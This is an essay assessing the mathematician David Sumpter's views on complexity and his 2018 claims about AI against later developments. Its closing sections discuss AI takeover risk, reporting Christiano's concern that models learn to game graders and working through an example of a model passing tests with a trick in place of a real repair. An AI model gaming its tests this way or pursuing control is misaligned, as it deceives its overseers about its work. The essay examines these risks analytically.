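We can still find upper limits on K, because it is at most the combined length of any compressed file and the program that unpacks it. This fits Sumpter's view of science as a search for ever shorter explanations. A scientist can prove that a new explanation is shorter than the old one. AI can speed up the search, but neither AI nor a scientist has a general way to prove that an explanation is the shortest possible.

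A common objection to Kolmogorov complexity (K) is that pure noise scores highest. Shuffling the pixels in a photograph of a dog raises K, although most people would say that it removes the complexity. The best reply is to divide a description into one part for the structure and another for the remaining randomness. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, do this for an observer with limited computing power. They find the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within that limit, and count only the information in the model, which they call epiplexity. The shuffled photograph then scores low, because there is nothing to learn from it beyond how common each colour is. A thousand zeros also score low. The original photograph scores higher, because a model of it has to include information about edges, fur and legs.

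A drawback of this reply is that complexity now depends on the observer. Finzi and colleagues use the example of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the game's rule, but one with less has to learn which shapes emerge, how they move and what happens when they collide, and can end up with a larger model than the program that produced the data. This view of complexity is closer to how people understand a football team or a government than Kolmogorov's original definition is.

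### What Rule 110 rules out

Matthew Cook's proof that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, published in 2004, sets a different kind of limit. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Cook's construction translates a program into a starting row for Rule 110, so that a certain pattern eventually appears only if the program finishes. A method that could always determine whether the pattern will appear would also solve Turing's problem, so no such method exists.

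Unlike the limit from chaos, which comes from imperfect measurement, this one applies even if you know the starting row perfectly. It applies to people as well as machines, unless human thought can do something that no program can, as the physicist Roger Penrose has argued.

But the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every starting row, and many rows are easy to predict. A row of zeros stays a row of zeros, and the pattern from a single 1 eventually becomes predictable. Forecasts for a fixed time are always possible too. The value of a cell after 1,000 steps depends on 2,001 starting cells and takes a million updates to work out, which a laptop can do in under a second. The proof also needs an infinite row. A ring of 100 cells has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so it must eventually repeat, although checking all the states would take far too long.

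Approximate forecasts may be possible even where exact ones are slow. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showing that systems like Rule 110 can be partly predictable. Nobody has shown that a friendship or a government can carry out every possible computation, in Cook's sense, so calling them complex doesn't show that their futures are undecidable.

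### Training language models on automata

Zhang and colleagues also used automata to train language models. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, each on a single elementary rule. The training data consisted of windows of 100 cells over 60 steps, and the models learned to predict later rows. The researchers then froze the main part of each model, retrained only its input and output layers, and tested it on pattern puzzles and on predicting moves in chess games between strong players.

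Models trained on chaotic and complex rules generally learned the puzzles faster than those trained on stable and periodic ones, and models trained on complex rules did best at chess. Although the current row and the rule are enough to predict the next row, the models trained on more complicated patterns also gave weight to earlier rows. Zhang and colleagues think this helped the models with other tasks, and they conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity.

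That is a broad claim to base on small models and three tasks. They also suggest that the chaotic Rules 105, 146 and 150 did badly because they may be too random to learn from, but this is doubtful. In Rule 150 a cell becomes 1 exactly when an odd number of the three cells above it are 1, and Rule 105 does the reverse. Like Rule 90, both have easy formulas for any later row. Neural networks often have trouble learning to tell odd from even, which may be the real reason.

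A larger experiment gives better evidence that automata can be useful training material. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used 12 by 12 grids of cells with ten possible values, and a small random neural network as the rule. Each sequence had a new rule, so a model had to infer it from the examples rather than memorise it. After a short period of this training, the models moved on to ordinary training on text, mathematics or code. Their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about what comes next, was 4 to 6 per cent lower than that of models without the automata stage, and they reached a given level up to 1.6 times faster. A first stage using 164 million tokens (units of data) from automata even improved results more than one using 1.6 billion tokens of text.

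The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. With 32 attempts allowed, the success rate on school mathematics problems rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, so the effect on much larger commercial models is unknown.

Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how far the program gzip could compress each sequence, which gives a practical upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity. Models later trained on code did best if they had first trained on automata that compressed to 30–40 per cent of their original size. Models later trained on web text did best with automata above 50 per cent. The code itself compressed to 32 per cent and the web text to 60–70 per cent. The best level of complexity therefore depends on the task, which is evidence against a single best level at the edge of chaos.

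### Prediction and understanding

An interview with David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, in The Transmitter (2025) covers entropy, evolution, dynamics and computation as the four pillars of complexity science. Krakauer distinguishes models that predict from theories that give understanding. Weather forecasting illustrates the difference. Lorenz's three equations can't forecast a real storm, but they explain why forecasts fail. GraphCast forecasts real weather well, but a meteorologist would learn very little from reading its 36.7 million parameters. Results from Pangu-Weather suggest that the two aims can conflict, since the version that behaved more like the real atmosphere made worse forecasts.

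Sumpter's emphasis on short explanations seems to favour Lorenz, but GraphCast is also a short description, at least of the broad patterns in the weather records it learned from. Those records cover 37 years of global weather and contain roughly 300 billion numbers at the resolution Vonich and Hakim used, about 8,000 times as many as GraphCast has parameters. Length alone therefore doesn't settle the comparison. A person can't hold GraphCast in mind and apply it to a new problem, however, and if complex thinking is meant to produce understanding, its explanations have to be short enough for people to use in this way. That is a much stricter test than being shorter than the data.

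## What has Sumpter said about AI, and how has it held up?

Sumpter made his boldest statements about AI in 2018, five years before *Four Ways of Thinking*. His book *Outnumbered*, published that year, is sceptical about algorithms that analyse people, influence them or are supposed to become like them. Brian Clegg (2018) writes in his review that Sumpter often builds a working model of an algorithm and then shows how feeble it is. Sumpter also criticises Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that offered political campaigns a way to reach voters through their personalities. He jokes that its model would have had Democrats target Harry Potter fans and Republicans target campers and Starbucks coffee drinkers. According to Kirkus Reviews (2018), Sumpter concludes that fake news has a barely detectable effect on the average reader's opinions.

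Sumpter was blunter that November in an Uppsala University interview, *Algorithms have a level of intelligence just below that of a bacterium*, which contains five claims.

| Claim in 2018 | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Reports of what algorithms can do are exaggerated | Conspiracy groups in online bubbles are 1–5 per cent of the population, and meet counter-arguments when they spread |
| Algorithms judge no better than people | Studies found the two about equally reliable |
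| Algorithms pick up human prejudice | They learn from texts and decisions that already contain it |
| Their intelligence is just below a bacterium's | *E. coli* knows what food to look for, and algorithms don't |
| AI is unlikely to take over the world within a century | Algorithms are too unintelligent to be frightening |

The comparison with a bacterium comes from Sumpter's background in biology, which began with a doctorate on how bee colonies organise themselves, according to Uppsala University's *David Sumpter creates structure in apparent randomness* (2020). In the interview, Sumpter puts the human brain at the top of a scale of intellectual development and ranks insects above algorithms. He bases that ranking on an experiment in Britain, in which researchers gave a bumblebee food when it pushed a ball into a goal and let another bumblebee watch. The second bee then did the same. Sumpter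 concluded that insects can learn from each other "in a way that algorithms and robots cannot".

Two of these claims are hard to reconcile. If an algorithm predicts reoffending as well as a person does, it can do something no bacterium can. Both claims can be true only if intelligence means something other than accuracy, and Sumpter doesn't define intelligence in the interview.

### From sceptic to user

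A few years later, Sumpter put more weight on the power of algorithms. *The Ten Equations That Rule the World*, a promotional text from the pandemic years for his book of that name, describes a small group of mathematicians and engineers whose equations have changed social media, finance and AI. He calls the consequences "far-reaching" and "partly good and partly bad". *The games we play* (Birhane and Sumpter, May 2022) recommended that machine learning adopt a practice from people who model complex systems. They often keep several models that contradict each other, because each is useful for something.

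Soon after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, Sumpter was teaching football scouts to use it, in a class advertised in Training Ground Guru's *On-demand* (2023 or later). The class covered "what to believe and what not to believe" and introduced ScoutGPT, a program that writes reports on players from data. ScoutGPT belongs to Twelve, a football data company that Sumpter co-founded, so he has had a commercial interest in language models since then.

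Sumpter's clearest statement of his position at this stage is in Get Goalside's *Understand football and you'll understand AI*, a newsletter article that probably dates from between late 2023 and spring 2025. He says there that machine learning is "mostly statistics and fitting curves to data", and says of language models that "we don't use them to model the world". Twelve's statistical and mechanistic models do that, and the language model describes their results in words, much as a chart shows them visually.

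Caut, Rouillard and colleagues (2025), in *Representing data in words*, with Sumpter as a co-author, set out how this works. They call the result a "wordalisation". For each measure of a player's performance, a program first calculates how unusual the player is:

z = (x − μ)/σ

Here x is the player's figure, μ the average for the comparison group and σ the standard deviation. A fixed template turns z into a label. A z above 1.5 is "outstanding", one from −0.5 to 0.5 is "average" and one from −1 to −0.5 is "below average". The language model is used only after this step. It receives the labels, a role to play, some background on football and a few examples of good answers, and rewrites the labels as a readable paragraph. The paper's opening example is the England striker Harry Kane.

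| Measure | z | Label from the template | Language model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 2.041 | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Assists | −0.717 | Below average | Below average |
| Key passes | −0.474 | Average | Below average |

The last row is an error. It is only slightly unfair to Kane, because −0.474 is close to the boundary, but the method is meant to prevent statements like this.

To measure how often such errors occur, Caut and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write descriptions in three ways and then judge whether each contained unsupported conclusions. It made such errors in 91 per cent of cases with no data, 50 per cent with raw z-scores and 18 per cent with the full method. The 91 per cent figure means little, because the instructions required an answer even without data. The fall from 50 to 18 per cent is more interesting, but the same model wrote and judged the texts.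 When 26 people rated the texts against charts of the data, they found the wordalisations more engaging than the texts written from raw z-scores, but not significantly more faithful or more useful. These ratings don't confirm the gain in accuracy, though the sample was small enough to miss a real difference.

Sumpter's public statements then became more enthusiastic. In June 2025 Twelve was offering Earpiece, a scouting assistant that works through WhatsApp, and Sumpter said it was "democratising access to football data" (Training Ground Guru, *Members to have free access to AI Scouting Assistant*, 2025). By May 2026 he was saying, in a talk for FIFA, "With AI, anyone can find a Florian Wirtz", referring to the German international (Sumpter, *David Sumpter on football analytics and artificial intelligence*, 2026). The summary of the talk adds that the systems should assist scouts and not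 replace them. If anyone can find such a player, several clubs will bid for him and his price will be high.

Sumpter's teaching shows a larger change. *How agentic AI is changing academia* (2026) is the first lesson in his free course on agentic AI, meaning models that carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running their own code. The lesson covers "what changed in January 2026" and why many researchers recoiled. Later lessons include "Doing a statistical test using Claude", "Checking the methods are correct" and "Agentic AI can do your students' homework". Another of his courses, on statistics and data science, goes from importing data to a finished report and ends with "Fully automated research?".

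In the 2025 method, ordinary code did the statistics and the language model did only the writing. In the 2026 courses, the model also does statistics, and the researcher checks it. This suggests that Sumpter now thinks much better of AI than in 2018, though this is an inference from what the courses teach, not a retraction in Sumpter's own words.

### Exaggeration and judgement

Sumpter's scepticism about Cambridge Analytica and fake news concerned specific products and fears, and later progress in AI doesn't refute it. But *Outnumbered* also shows that a simple algorithm can have a large influence. Clegg was struck by its account of how "also liked" recommendations turn small early leads into runaway, nearly random successes.

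A standard model from probability theory shows how. Two equally good books have sold one copy each, and every new buyer picks one with a probability equal to its share of sales so far. After 100 more sales, every possible split from 101–1 to 1–101 is equally likely. About one time in five, one book has more than nine tenths of the sales. The algorithm therefore determines which author gets rich, although it uses no information about the books beyond their sales.

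Sumpter's claim that the abilities of algorithms are exaggerated is out of date as a general statement, but it is still a useful warning for anyone reading a sales pitch, including Twelve's. In a note attached to his 2026 talk, FIFA warned that AI-generated forecasts don't always come true and said that researchers need to study how clubs can validate the models.

The claim about judgement has held up less well. Sumpter said in 2018 that algorithms were no better at assessing the future than "some random person". By 2020, statistical models had predicted better than people on several sets of criminal records, and in 2026 the best AI forecasters are close to professionals at predicting public events. Individual lives remain hard for both people and algorithms to predict.

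### The word-analogy test

Sumpter's example of prejudice was the word puzzle "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" He said the correct answer is also "computer programmer", but the algorithm returns "housewife" because it was trained on texts in which women traditionally worked at home.

Programs of this kind represent each word as a list of numbers, which they learn from the words that tend to appear near it. To solve the puzzle, the program takes the numbers for "programmer", subtracts those for "man", adds those for "woman" and finds the word whose numbers are closest to the result. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two, and the second is higher for words that writers use more often about men.

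| Word | Numbers | Distance from (5, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | (5, 1) | 2.0 |
| Housewife | (2, −2) | 3.2 |
| Carpenter | (4, 3) | 4.1 |

If "man" is (0, 1) and "woman" is (0, −1), the calculation gives

(5, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (5, −1)

The nearest word is "programmer", the answer Sumpter wanted. But the usual code never returns a word from the question, so it skips "programmer" and gives "housewife". Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot made this objection in *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020). If Sumpter's student used the usual code, "computer programmer" was never a possible answer, so the result can't show that the algorithm ranked "housewife" above it.

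The rule excludes words in the question from the possible answers, because the method would otherwise often return one of them. The method's most famous success, king minus man plus woman gives queen, also depends on this rule, since the word nearest to the result is usually "king".

The objection defeats the example but not Sumpter's conclusion, which has held up best of the five claims. In the invented numbers, "programmer" is on the male side and "housewife" on the female side, and researchers can measure that directly, without a puzzle. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan did so in 2017 with word lists learned from the web. The more closely a job title was associated with female words, the larger the share of women in that job in the United States tended to be. Some of these associations accurately reflect who does which job. They become prejudice when a program uses them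 to judge an individual, for instance by ranking a woman's application for a programming job lower.

### Below a bacterium

*E. coli* finds food by swimming in a straight line for a while, then tumbling and setting off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when food is becoming more concentrated, so on average it drifts towards the food. A programmer could have written this rule in a few lines long before 2018. Two years before the interview, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. So the comparison was already doubtful when Sumpter made it, unless it was about something other than solving problems.

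By late 2026 it is plainly wrong as a description of what AI can do. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. On 8 September, news came that another OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution in 2000. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (October 2026) describes the result as the culmination of a turbulent summer. Mathematicians now worry about their future, and Saunders (2026), in *AI has solved a host of big maths problems*, sees a threat to the whole field.

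AI can also do long software tasks on its own. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access, but they still had to do original security research to get in.

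The bumblebee argument has held up no better. A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its instructions. Caut and colleagues rely on this, and found the examples essential to the quality of the player reports. One model can write the examples for another, which is fairly similar to a bee learning by watching. One difference is that the model's parameters don't change, so it needs the examples again next time unless someone trains it further or a program saves them.

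Sumpter could reply that a bacterium finds its own food, repairs itself and reproduces, whereas a model works on the Navier–Stokes problem because someone gave it the problem, the computers and the electricity. That difference is real, but it is one of independence. A single scale from bacteria to humans can't show it, because today's AI is far above a bacterium in some respects and below it in others.

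### Will AI take over?

Sumpter's forecast covers a century, so nobody can yet say whether it is right. But the only reason given for it in the interview, that algorithms were less intelligent than a bacterium, no longer holds.

Others now expect the danger much sooner. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

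Suppose a model gets a point if the program it repairs passes its tests. An honest repair passes 60 per cent of the time, and a trick that gets past the tests without repairing anything passes 80 per cent of the time, so training favours the trick. If graders catch a share d of the tricks and give them nothing, the trick averages 0.8(1 − d) points, and the honest repair scores higher only if d is above a quarter. Making the model more capable doesn't solve this by itself, because it may lead to tricks that are harder for graders to catch as well as better honest repairs.

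Doubts about AI's ability don't answer this argument, which is about what training rewards. They can answer the larger argument about an AI takeover, because a system would need both the ability and the inclination to seize control. That reply was sufficient for the near future in 2018, but it is much weaker now that models can break into networks unaided. A scale of intelligence also doesn't measure danger, since some strains of *E. coli* kill people without understanding anything.

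To take over the world, a model would have to do much more than cheat on a test. It would have to pursue control consistently, across many tasks and against people trying to stop it. The test example doesn't show that training produces such an aim. Christiano's figure of three years is an expert's judgement, not a calculation.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are sceptical without assuming that AI is weak. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects are felt. A hospital or a court takes years to change how it works, however good the software is. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They want governments and other institutions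 to reform and society to become more resilient.

This argument is much better than the one about the bacterium. It answers Christiano only to the extent that organisations wait to rely on AI until they can check what it does. Slow adoption by hospitals offers little protection if AI companies give their own models wide access early. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They treat this as a reason to expect slower change, but it may also support Christiano's worry, because graders are easiest to fool when answers are hard to check.
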